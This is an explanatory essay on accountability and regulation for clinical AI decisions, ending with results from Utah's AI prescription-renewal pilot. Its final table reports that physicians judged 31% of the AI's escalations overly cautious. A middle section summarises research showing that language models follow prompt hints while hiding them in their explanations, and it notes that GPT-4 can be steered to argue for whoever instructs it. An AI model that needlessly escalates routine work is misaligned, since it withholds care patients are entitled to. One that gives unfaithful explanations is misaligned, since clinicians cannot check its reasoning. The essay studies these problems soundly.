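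After an injury, a hospital can do most of what a patient wants. It can explain what happened, apologise, pay compensation and fix the fault, and its computer logs may record more than a tired doctor remembers. But if an AI made the decision, the hospital can't point to a person who considered the patient's case and judged the risk worth taking. Few people would mind that for a potassium test, but many would if the decision were to stop treating a dying parent. A human decision-maker also helps before anything goes wrong, because the patient can ask her why she recommends a drug, and she can change her mind. If an AI decides, the patient needs access to someone with the authority to overrule it.

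Patients seem willing to hold an institution responsible. Daniel (2024), in *Who is Responsible For AI Gone Wrong?*, reports that endoscopy patients named both doctors and hospitals as responsible. The leaders of the Federation of State Medical Boards have argued that physicians should remain accountable for their use of AI. That principle is hard to apply when no physician used the system. KFF reports that the federation convened a group in October 2026 to consider systems that diagnose or prescribe with little or no direct supervision.

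Someone can answer for an AI system's clinical decisions without a human making each one, but the hospital and the system's maker must agree beforehand who will explain the decisions, pay for any harm and put things right. If neither accepts those duties, the hospital has a good reason to leave the decision with a clinician, however accurate the system is.

### How malpractice law treats advice

In an American malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the clinician owed him a duty, fell below the standard of care and injured him as a result. The standard is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the circumstances, though the details vary by state. Neither following nor rejecting a system's advice is negligent in itself. The table applies these principles to patients who were injured, assuming that a clinician who rejects unusual advice gives the usual care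 instead.

| The system's advice | What the clinician does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care, wrong for this patient | Follows it | Not liable |
| Usual care, right for this patient | Rejects it | Liable |
| Unusual care, wrong for this patient | Follows it | Liable |
| Unusual care, right for this patient | Rejects it | Not liable |

The first row has an exception. A clinician is liable for giving the usual care if a competent clinician would have seen that it didn't suit the patient. Otherwise, she is legally safest using the system to confirm what she would have done anyway. She therefore has a legal reason to disregard it when it suggests something better than usual care, which is when it could help the patient most.

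However, Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) reports that the standard may come to include AI. If most competent doctors consulted a system before sending home a patient with chest pain, a doctor who didn't might be negligent, and the case in the last row of the table would no longer be safe.

NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that on 9 November 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates voted to seek laws that shield physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation. Without this protection, doctors might try to avoid lawsuits by following advice they believed was wrong, and their review would be of little use. But the expert panel at Penda Health found that clinicians often set aside good advice without sufficient reason, and complete immunity would weaken their incentive to take warnings seriously. A narrower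 law could establish that rejecting AI advice is not negligent in itself, but still hold doctors responsible for the care they gave instead.

This leaves open how much weight a doctor should give the advice. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, thought philosophers and bioethicists should pay that question more attention. Nicholson Price and colleagues, writing in *JAMA*, more practically suggested that physicians learn when to apply an available algorithm and how much confidence to place in it (summarised in Ridley, *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*).

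### When the system acts

When the AI acts autonomously, a court has no clinician's decision to compare with the standard of care. An injured patient would probably have to sue the hospital, the AI's maker or both. Hospitals are usually liable for their employees' negligence, but software is not an employee. The patient would more likely argue that the hospital itself was negligent, for example by letting a system tested only on adults prescribe for children, or by ignoring a month of reports about wrong doses. When the AI acts under supervision, the patient could also sue the reviewing clinician.

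A patient suing the maker would usually allege that the product was defectively designed or came with inadequate warnings. Such claims are difficult because some courts have hesitated to treat software as a product. The patient may also have to show that a safer design was feasible, which requires expert evidence about a program that can answer the same question differently each time.

Makers of drugs and devices can often defend themselves by proving that they warned the doctor, who was supposed to use the warning on the patient's behalf. That defence looks much weaker when no doctor is involved. Letting AI act on its own would therefore probably shift some liability from clinicians to makers, even without new legislation. The businesses involved can shift the cost again between themselves by contract, and Utah's agreement for its prescription-renewal pilot includes its own liability terms.

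An injured patient may still receive no compensation. Suppose a system writes 10,000 prescriptions and injures 5 patients, where clinicians would have injured 20. If the hospital monitored the system carefully and nobody could have built a safer one, there may be no negligence and no defect. The same thing can happen today to a patient of a careful doctor. A fund that pays without proof of fault, like the US fund for certain vaccine injuries, would compensate the five patients. But it would give makers less reason to improve their systems unless the amount they paid into the fund rose with the number of injuries.

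These are predictions from general principles, because the courts have provided little guidance. *AI and Medical Errors* (2026) reported in April that there was no clear legal precedent for errors involving chatbots and other decision support tools, and no American malpractice ruling on a language model's advice appears to have changed that. *Raine v. OpenAI*, discussed in Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?*, alleges that ChatGPT's output contributed to the death of a user, Adam Raine. No physician was involved, so the legal focus is on the product. A ruling could affect later claims against makers, but it would not establish how to divide responsibility between a maker, a hospital and a clinician.

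### The dispute over developers

In October 2026, groups representing healthcare providers lobbied the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the groups argued the makers are best equipped to evaluate these tools. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) had already asked the agency for risk-based standards for measuring how vendors' and developers' devices perform after deployment.

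In its November policy, the AMA wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable, instead of the physician, when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes the AMA's liability framework, released on 29 October, as dividing responsibility for decisions, actions and failures among the different parties.

Doctors' and hospitals' argument for making makers liable has some force, even though they would benefit from the change. A maker can run thousands of test cases, collect reports from every hospital that uses the system, and change the model, while a ward doctor sees only her own patients. Liability would also give makers a reason to test more, which seems necessary if the most adopted tools "have been least evaluated", a complaint in Medical Brief's coverage of a 2025 *JAMA* summit. But the argument doesn't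 cover errors that arise inside the hospital. At MD Anderson, the Watson tool's data went out of date because the hospital had changed its record system, which the maker could not have prevented by testing beforehand.

Companies have mostly opposed new regulatory duties. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepts that riskier devices should need more evidence and more controls after sale, but it wants the FDA to judge each device on the specific tasks it is meant to perform, not on a general idea of competence. An industry group quoted by RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals, called extra powers over generative AI "unnecessary" unless someone first identifies a gap in the existing rules. Healthcare Dive reports that in an earlier round of comments on monitoring AI devices in use, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for reporting, while device companies asked the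 FDA to rely on its existing framework.

Those positions concern what companies must demonstrate to a regulator. Compensation is a separate question, decided mostly by state courts, so the providers could get everything they asked of the FDA and still be sued. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency had received hundreds of comments on its discussion paper by 3 November.

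The word "developer" can also cover two companies, one that trains a general language model and another that builds a medical device with it. Under the approach in the FDA's paper, the agency could receive a file about the underlying model, but the device's sponsor would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). This rule makes sense for approval, since only the sponsor knows what the device is for. It could work badly for compensation, because a small firm may have neither the money to pay injured patients nor the means to retrain someone else's model. The AMA's test of control and knowledge would make the model's developer share liability for faults that only it can fix. The hospital would answer for how it set the system up, and the clinician for decisions she had the time and information to make.

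### Two patients with the same findings

Settling who is responsible for a treatment does not settle which treatment is right. Suppose two women of 70 have the same incurable lung cancer, the same test results and the same general health. In this invented case, each can expect 8 fairly good months without chemotherapy. With it she can expect 12 months, but exhaustion and nausea will dominate 5 of them. Let $q$ be how much she values one of those bad months compared with a good one. Chemotherapy is worth $7 + 5q$ good months to her, so it is the better choice if

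$$7 + 5q > 8, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.2.$$

One woman's granddaughter is getting married in eleven months, and she would put up with a lot to be there. She values a bad month at 0.6 of a good one, which makes chemotherapy worth 10 good months. The other woman wants to be at home in her garden and dreads the hospital. She values a bad month at 0.1, which makes chemotherapy worth 7.5. The first accepts and the second declines, and both choose well. A larger trial could correct the estimates of 8, 12 and 5 months, but it could not determine $q$, the value each woman gives a bad month.

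McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argued that Watson for Oncology did not account for this difference. It ranked treatments by survival statistics, which built in an unstated preference for a longer life, so it would have ranked chemotherapy first for both women. McDougall feared a return to paternalism, with the computer replacing the doctor as the one who knows best. She argued that the patient's values should drive the ranking from the start, even if doctor and patient could discuss those values once they had the list. She proposed "value-flexible" systems that rank treatments according to each patient's goals.

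Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replied that McDougall confuses AI with machine learning, overlooks how large datasets could personalise medicine, and fails to distinguish evidence-based advice from decision-making. That last distinction is a fair defence of Watson, which left the choice to people. Still, the woman who loves her garden may find it harder to refuse a treatment that the screen marks in green as recommended. The defence also covers only systems that advise, and McDougall's objection would apply in full to one that acted on its own ranking.

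Large datasets don't remove the problem either. If 80 percent of similar patients choose chemotherapy, it is reasonable to guess that a woman who can't speak would choose it too, but the figure doesn't justify overruling a patient who can say what she wants.

A better reply is that the system could ask each woman about her values. It could describe the bad months, offer her pairs of outcomes to choose between, estimate her $q$ and show how the ranking changes. It could spend an hour on this in her own language, which few oncologists can do. If it did this well, the argument from values would no longer favour the clinician over the system, because that argument supports the patient's authority, and a doctor's values can differ from hers as a program's can.

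Asking about preferences is harder than measuring blood pressure. Many people don't know how they feel about a trade-off until they have talked it through, and the wording can influence them. A treatment that 90 percent of patients survive sounds better than one that kills 10 percent. A good doctor may also question a preference. She might learn that a woman is refusing treatment because it gave her mother terrible nausea decades ago, and explain that today's drugs control nausea better. An AI system could ask about this too, but whoever designs its questions gains influence over the answers, and the patient may not notice. When a patient is unconscious or confused, the hospital still needs a relative or another representative to speak for them.

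Language models can adapt easily to different values, which is both useful and risky. In 2024, GPT-4 wrote three letters about a short 14-year-old boy with a borderline growth hormone result. Writing as his specialist, it strongly recommended hormone treatment to his insurer. Writing as the insurer, it refused to pay because the evidence didn't show a clear medical need. Writing to the boy as his parents, it said that they loved him as he was and that treatment could bring unnecessary risks.

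The instructions for the specialist and the parents already specified which side to take, so the letters show more about how easily someone can steer the model than about what it would recommend unprompted. That is still a concern for a hospital, because the same model can be instructed to follow a patient's goals or an insurer's, and the patient doesn't see the instructions. Training also adds other people's preferences. About 40 contractors helped train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, by writing example answers and ranking its outputs.

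A hospital could test this with cases like those of the two women, giving the system identical findings with different stated wishes and checking that the advice changes. It could then vary details that shouldn't matter, such as who pays, and check that the advice stays the same.

### Telling patients and letting them refuse

At a 2024 meeting of the FDA's digital health advisory committee, the patient advocate Grace Cordovano cited a survey in which about 91 percent of patients wanted to be told if AI was used in their care decisions or communications, according to MedTech Dive. The committee agreed that patients and clinicians may both need to be told when a device relies on generative AI. KFF reports new polling that suggests more adults are open to health uses of AI if a human does the final review.

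These answers probably overstate how strongly people feel, because respondents give up nothing by saying yes. They don't show how many patients would wait five hours for a doctor rather than accept a system's decision. Because patients prefer human review, a hospital might also be tempted to reassure them by naming a reviewer who has no time to check the system's decisions.

How much a hospital tells a patient about its use of the system should depend on the system's role. If hospitals announced every time a doctor used it to look up a dose, patients would soon stop reading the notices. If the system recommended the treatment the doctor is proposing, the patient has more reason to know, since the recommendation may contain judgements about what matters to him. If the system will act by itself, he should know in time to object. American informed-consent law mainly concerns the risks, benefits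 and alternatives of a treatment, so it is uncertain how much of this disclosure it already requires.

Congress may address the question. On 29 October 2026, Senator Bill Cassidy released a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act, which would define federal oversight of AI health products and create a way to pay for them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). The advocacy group Stand for Health Freedom responded with *The PATIENT AI Act Needs a Patient Rights Framework* (2026), which asks Congress to require disclosure whenever AI materially influences a diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment recommendation, and explicit consent before an autonomous service is used. Under its proposal, patients could decline an autonomous service without losing coverage or paying a penalty, and would have access to care from a human. This would sensibly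 give patients stronger rights as the system gains authority.

The right to decline is of little use to patients unless a clinician can take over. If 3 of 60 patients refuse the system at night, one junior doctor can probably see them all. If 30 refuse, some will wait for hours, and the hospital will lose much of the system's benefit. The hospital would have to estimate how many patients will refuse before reducing its staff. It is harder to let patients refuse the system's advice than its autonomous action, because a doctor can't forget a recommendation she has already read, so she would have to ask the patient before opening it.

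## Where medical device law draws the line

Regulators influence which systems reach hospitals and for what purpose. In the United States, much depends on whether a question-answering system is a medical device. Software that only puts text on a screen can still be a device, because the federal definition depends on its purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The maker of a device that carries real risk usually needs the FDA's authorisation to sell it, and has to provide evidence that it is safe and effective. Device law therefore doesn't forbid a system to make clinical decisions, but the maker has to justify that role to a regulator.

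### The four criteria

In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. Images and signals: it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
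2. Medical information: it displays, analyses or prints information about a patient or other medical information, such as guidelines and published studies.
3. Recommendation: it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Independent review: it enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

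The criteria on images and information concern what goes into the software. A radiologist's written report and a single blood glucose result are medical information. A scan is an image, and the readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. A phone photograph of a rash also counts as a medical image if the software analyses it for a medical purpose. A language model could therefore qualify for the exemption when a doctor types a description of the rash but not when she uploads the photograph.

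The recommendation criterion covers only advice to professionals, so software that advises patients or their carers is a device. For professionals, the FDA accepts a list of options, even a ranked one, but not a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". One of its examples is software that reads a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a report and ranks the possible treatments. The scored list for the man with atrial fibrillation and a recent bleed would meet this criterion, even though it amounted to advice.

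The FDA recommends that makers meet the independent review criterion by stating which patients the software is for, what data it needs, and how they developed and tested it. The output should also point out missing data. In one of the FDA's examples, software lists treatments for kidney failure, names the guideline it uses, and shows how the patient's details match the guideline's conditions. Software like this could not warn about a bleed it had no record of, though it could point out that the man's record contains no letters from other hospitals.

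Training software on a large dataset does not exempt it from regulation as a medical device. The FDA describes a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It is still a device because the doctor can't see what information it used or which variables influenced the recommendation. Software that ranks cancer drugs can be exempt if it explains the ranking and identifies the studies behind it. Watson for Oncology would have had difficulty meeting this condition, since its users had to ask IBM how it scored its options.

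The criterion depends on whether the maker designs the software so that doctors can review the basis for its recommendations, not on whether they do. Software that allows this review does not become a device even if a doctor accepts 40 recommendations in a row without looking. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis in practice. Requiring this test of all developers would be useful, because doctors in the trials often accepted wrong advice even when they had time to check it.

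### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) took a stricter view of software that gives a single recommendation, on the grounds that doctors are more likely to accept one answer without considering other information than to accept the top item of a list. The version of 6 January 2026, reissued on 29 January with a small correction, dropped that argument and changed how the agency treats such software.

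| Output or use | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Several options, ranked or not | Can be exempt | Can be exempt |
| One recommendation | Device | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Risk score | Device | Device, but the same policy covers some scores |
| Urgent decision | Device | Device |

The FDA calls its new policy enforcement discretion, which means the rules still apply but the agency does not intend to enforce them. The policy covers only software that meets the other three criteria. In the webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) list the agency's examples as failing the recommendation criterion. Some lawyers have described the policy too generously. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, suggests that software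 giving a single recommendation can now fall outside the definition of a device.

The distinction matters because, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the FDA can withdraw its enforcement discretion if it considers this necessary. A hospital might organise its antibiotic prescribing around a tool sold under that discretion and then find that the maker needs authorisation to keep selling it, although neither the software nor the statute has changed. Congress also let the government remove the full exemption from a particular type of software, but only after it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely, gives an opportunity for comment and issues a final order.

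Under the old rule, if a patient's allergies and test results left only one suitable drug, the maker had to add unsuitable ones to the list or accept regulation. Covington notes that this made it hard to both satisfy the FDA and follow good clinical practice. The new condition creates a different problem, because in practice the software will often determine whether only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term the FDA has not defined. If the software wrongly rules out the alternatives, the doctor sees one drug and no sign that others exist.

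Risk scores show how much the legal categories differ from the four roles. The ranked list of the man's treatments can be fully exempt. An estimate of his stroke risk only supplies information, yet it fails the recommendation criterion and depends on enforcement discretion. The agency would leave alone a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but would regulate the same tool if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

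Urgency used to count against software under the recommendation criterion. It now counts mainly under the independent review criterion, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation, but the practical result is the same. The FDA still does not define "time-critical", and its examples of risk scores leave a wide gap between a 24-hour prediction of a heart attack, which is too urgent, and a 90-day prediction of death after a lung transplant, which is not. A maker whose software predicts complications over the next week would have to ask the agency or guess whether that is too urgent.

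The FDA cites automation bias as the reason for its concern about urgent decisions. Cooley objects that the agency's only support for this is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. That is weak evidence for a rule about hospitals, but newer medical trials have found that doctors do worse when an AI gives them flawed advice. These trials did not compare a single recommendation with a list, so there is little direct evidence for or against the FDA's decision to relax its rule on single recommendations.

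The FDA published the guidance without first asking for public comment, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) suggests that opponents might challenge it in court on that ground. Even if it survives a challenge, the guidance does not bind the FDA or anyone else, so a maker can argue for a different reading of the statute.

### Four outputs under the American test

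Suppose a hospital's system produces four kinds of output for doctors. It uses only typed notes, laboratory results and written reports, and it explains its recommendations well enough for a doctor to check them when she has time.

| Output | Images and signals | Medical information | Recommendation | Independent review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guideline passage on pneumonia | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not a device |
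| A ranked differential diagnosis for a patient with months of joint pain | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not a device |
| One recommended antibiotic for a bladder infection | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Device, with enforcement discretion if no other option is appropriate |
| An instruction to give a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Device that the FDA regulates |

The guideline passage is the easiest case. The FDA accepts software that matches a patient's diagnosis to current guidelines. The passage itself serves as the basis for the answer, provided the system shows which guideline it comes from and how recent it is.

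The ranked list of diagnoses is exempt because the doctor has several possibilities to consider and time to examine them. If the software listed only rheumatoid arthritis because everything else was highly improbable, it would need enforcement discretion, meaning that the FDA chooses not to enforce its device requirements. Software that produced a similar list for a man whose chest pain began twenty minutes ago could be a regulated device, because the FDA regulates software that uses ECG reports and blood results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. The same program can therefore be exempt in an outpatient clinic and regulated in an emergency department.

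Antibiotic recommendations are harder to classify. The FDA gives the example of software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotic use. The agency presents this as a case with only one appropriate option but does not explain what rules out the others. Guidelines often accept several drugs for an ordinary bladder infection. If the software picks the cheapest of three acceptable antibiotics, the condition that only one option is appropriate does not seem to be met. The maker could avoid the problem by listing all three in order, which would give the doctor more to consider, though she might still choose the first.

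The FDA describes software that uses a radiologist's score from a head scan to indicate whether a doctor should start a specific stroke drug. Although the software doesn't analyse the scan itself, it is a device because it gives a specific instruction about an urgent treatment. If it did analyse the scan, it would also fail the non-device criteria on images and information.

The case for giving a system authority seemed strongest in urgent care at an understaffed hospital. American law allows a maker to offer a system for that purpose, but not through the route that avoids FDA review. This seems reasonable, because a doctor with no time to check the advice depends on someone having tested the system beforehand.

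### Whether a language model can show its basis

A language model can give reasons for any recommendation, but those reasons are also generated text and may leave out what determined the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues put hints in the prompt that pushed models towards a particular answer. The models followed the hints but almost never mentioned them in their explanations. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged doing so only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but a fluent explanation is still weak evidence of how a model reached its answer.

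In a hospital, the hint could come from the doctor. Suppose she asks whether ceftriaxone would be right for a woman with a kidney infection. The model agrees and cites the woman's fever, her kidney function and a guideline. All three reasons may be true, but if the doctor had suggested ciprofloxacin, the model might have agreed with that and given equally good reasons. The doctor can't tell this from the explanation.

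Whether such an answer meets the independent review criterion depends on what "basis" means. If it means the evidence that justifies the recommendation, the doctor can check the guideline and the woman's results herself, and how the model arrived at its answer matters little. Human specialists don't always know what led them to a diagnosis either, and colleagues still judge their advice by the reasons they give.

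"Basis" could also mean the process that produced the recommendation. The FDA's guidance gives this reading some support. It says understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient will help a doctor understand the basis, and the mammogram tool failed partly because it did not show which variables had influenced its output. A language model could appear to comply by naming some variables, even if others had determined its answer.

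The evidence alone seems sufficient when one source determines the choice. If a guideline recommends a drug for patients who meet three conditions, the doctor can check all three. But no single source covers the combination of problems in the man with atrial fibrillation, poor kidney function and a recent bleed, so the evidence alone is not sufficient for him. The recommendation depends on how the model weighed those problems against each other, and the doctor has only the model's description of how it did so. The criterion is supposed to let her weigh them herself, but if she has to do that, the recommendation saves her little work.

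The source of the model's knowledge is another problem. The FDA wants doctors to have a description of the data behind the software so they can judge whether it suits their patients. Developers of general language models rarely describe their training data in enough detail for that. According to Faruq and Deoras, one reporting tool in the guidance would fail the medical information criterion if it based a diagnosis on information that nobody could trace to accepted sources. By the same reasoning, a system that answers from retrieved guidelines has a better case for meeting the criterion than one that answers from its parameters. But in Zhang's tests, the quotes that models attached often didn't fully support their claims, so retrieval alone is not enough.

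A maker could test whether the system's explanations are reliable. If the explanation for avoiding penicillin is an allergy, the maker can remove the allergy from the record and see whether the recommendation changes. The maker can also change something the explanation does not mention, such as the drug the doctor suggested, and check that the recommendation stays the same. Passing many such tests would not prove that every explanation is complete, but it would give doctors a better reason to rely on the explanations.

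The 2026 guidance does not settle the matter. It mentions AI only in passing, as one method a maker might describe, and Covington notes that it does not directly address chatbots for clinicians. The FDA's two-axis framework for generative AI is only a proposal, and Lenz thinks the accompanying ideas for controls after sale may need new legal authority.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no exemption for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. Software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment, for individual patients. A program that only searches for guideline passages is usually not a device. In a 2017 case brought by the French industry association Snitem, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a program is a device if it compares a patient's data with drug information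 to detect dangerous interactions. The FDA lists such alerts among the software that can be exempt.

Rule 11 of the regulation then sets the class of the software. If it provides information that people use to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment, it is in at least class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if a decision could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the device before it goes on sale. EU guidance also considers how much the software contributes to the decision, so the worst imaginable outcome does not always determine the class.

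Under this rule, a notified body would probably have to assess both the ranked list for joint pain and the recommended antibiotic. Showing three antibiotics instead of one would not remove that requirement. The stroke instruction would belong in class III, because a wrong decision to give the drug could kill the patient.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems. AI that is a medical device counts as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, so most systems that recommend diagnoses or treatments would qualify. Article 14 requires the maker to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The extent of oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

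Article 14 does not expressly require a clinician to approve each output. A hospital could let a system adjust drug doses without individual review if someone monitored it and could intervene in time. The Act also requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The doctor with 240 orders to review in one shift could argue that her hospital had not given her that support.

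These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk in their own right, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A hospital should check both dates, because the listed uses include triaging emergency patients. Systems already on the market when the duties begin generally come under them only if their design changes significantly.

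Article 14 may never apply directly to most medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate reform of device law that would remove these devices from the direct scope of the high-risk requirements and leave the EU to add suitable requirements to device law instead. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, so these systems are still regulated during the delay.

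### The United Kingdom

Great Britain regulates medical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow the EU's older and less demanding directives. Northern Ireland applies the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Much decision support software in Great Britain has been in class I, where makers declare their own compliance. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has planned to move more of it into higher classes, and in 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. The UK has no general law equivalent to Article 14.

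Under MHRA guidance, software that only provides information for a professional's decision may not be a medical device. Software that calculates or interprets data is more likely to be one, particularly if the professional does not review the original data. Showing the guideline passage would probably not make the software a device, but recommending the antibiotic probably would.

### What each system treats as decisive

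All three systems begin with the maker's intended use but then give weight to different things.

| Law | Clinician can review the basis | Autonomy | Severity of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption | Required | Software that replaces or directs judgement does not qualify | Considered mostly through urgency |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | No exemption for it | Minor role | Determines the class |
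| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Users must be able to interpret the output | Affects the oversight required | Affects the oversight required |
| British device rules | Can help keep software outside the rules | Minor role | Minor role for much decision support |

The difference between US and EU law is clearest for serious decisions that are not urgent. A system that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient can avoid FDA review if the oncologist has time to examine the studies and the reasons for the ranking. The US approach relies on her to catch a bad ranking. In the EU, the same system would probably be in one of the two highest risk classes, because the wrong drug could seriously harm or kill the patient, and someone would have to assess the system before she used it.

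The American approach lets useful tools reach doctors sooner, and it works well if doctors do examine the basis for the recommendations. But the physicians in Chanda's study sometimes gave up correct answers even after reading the cited passages. An American hospital that buys an exempt system may be the first organisation other than the maker to test how often the system's recommendations are wrong and whether the hospital's doctors notice.

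## Granting decision-making authority in stages

A hospital that has to test a system itself could extend the system's authority one task at a time as it performs well, much as trainee doctors gain independence. A supervisor first watches a trainee put in a chest drain, later stays nearby while she does it, and eventually lets her do it alone. The same trainee may still need close supervision when she decides whether to stop a dying patient's treatment. In 2005 the medical educator Olle ten Cate introduced the term "entrustable professional activities" for such tasks, and many training programmes now judge how much supervision a trainee needs for each one.

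Granting authority in stages would mean giving a question-answering system a separate role for each task. A hospital might let it order a repeat of a routine blood test on its own but only advise on chemotherapy. Evidence about one kind of decision would support authority over only that kind.

The comparison with trainees has limits because models are less consistent than people. A trainee who handles chest drains carefully is usually careful with other procedures too, and asks for help when something looks odd. Medscape (2026) quotes a researcher, McCoy, on the "fragile frontier" of models, meaning that a model can do extremely well on one test and fail badly on another. A system that safely renews blood pressure tablets might be unsafe at starting them, because that also requires making a diagnosis and choosing a drug and first dose.

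Unlike a trainee, an AI system can also be replaced by a new version after passing a test. Many medical products run on another company's model, and Applied Clinical Trials notes that that company may change it on its own initiative. An update that improves a system overall can still make it worse at a task it had already passed. Even if the model stays the same, the system's authority can widen gradually, as the maker adds a few drugs one month and the hospital drops a check the next.

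### The Utah prescription pilot

The best-known attempt to widen an AI's authority in stages is outside hospitals. Doctronic, a telehealth company, runs a website where Utah residents can ask an AI to renew a prescription that a clinician wrote. Utah announced the pilot on 6 January 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes it as the first known American effort to rely solely on AI for renewals, though doctors reviewed the AI's decisions at first.

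The patient proves his identity and uploads a photograph of his pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. The patient then answers questions about the drug's purpose and effectiveness, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. If renewal seems appropriate, the system sends the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the patient to a Doctronic doctor, whom he can also request at any point. The system is not allowed to prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

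Utah had to waive some of its own rules because prescribing is reserved for licensed professionals. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The state's licensing division agreed to take no action against Doctronic over these renewals if the company kept to the contract. The waiver also protects clinicians whose only part in a renewal is being the named prescriber, so a prescription can carry the name of a doctor who never considered it. The agreement leaves patients free to sue and does not waive federal law.

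The contract lists 192 drugs and excludes controlled substances. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the pilot also excludes injectables and drugs for pain management and attention deficit disorder. The list includes ibuprofen and celecoxib, so the excluded pain drugs are presumably opioids. It omits warfarin and lithium, for which a slightly wrong dose can be dangerous, but includes the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban. Doctronic called routine renewal a "lower risk patient encounter" in its proposal, which is plausible for vitamin E but less so for an anticoagulant.

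Before the launch, Doctronic's main evidence was a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations. Its treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of them, although the leading diagnosis matched in only 81 percent. Urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-term drug, so Utah needed to test renewals directly. The contract sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
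|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, afterwards |

Phase one is the advisory role, since the patient gets no medication until a doctor approves the renewal. Phase two is supervised action if a doctor reviews the renewal before the patient takes the first tablet, and autonomous action if the review comes later. Most renewals in phase three are autonomous.

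The order of the phases makes sense, but the samples are too small to reliably detect rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be a 78 percent chance of seeing none among 250 patients with one renewal each, and a 29 percent chance of seeing none among the first 1,250. Phase three could miss such errors for months, because if 10 of 10,000 monthly renewals were dangerous, a random 5 percent sample would have only a 40 percent chance of including any of them.

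The contract also names measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no scores that the pilot must reach to continue.

### What the first results show

In May, the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the percentages but not the number of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* calls the sample small but doesn't give the number either. If the contract's limit for phase one applied, the results cover at most 250 patients. The last column shows how many cases each percentage would represent out of 250.

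| Result | Share | Number if there were 250 cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of all cases | 180 |
| Physician agreed | 91% of recommended renewals | 164 |
| Physician wanted more information | 9% of recommended renewals | 16 |
| AI escalated to a physician | 28% of all cases | 70 |
| Physician found the escalation appropriate | 69% of escalations | 48 |
| Physician found it overly cautious | 31% of escalations | 22 |

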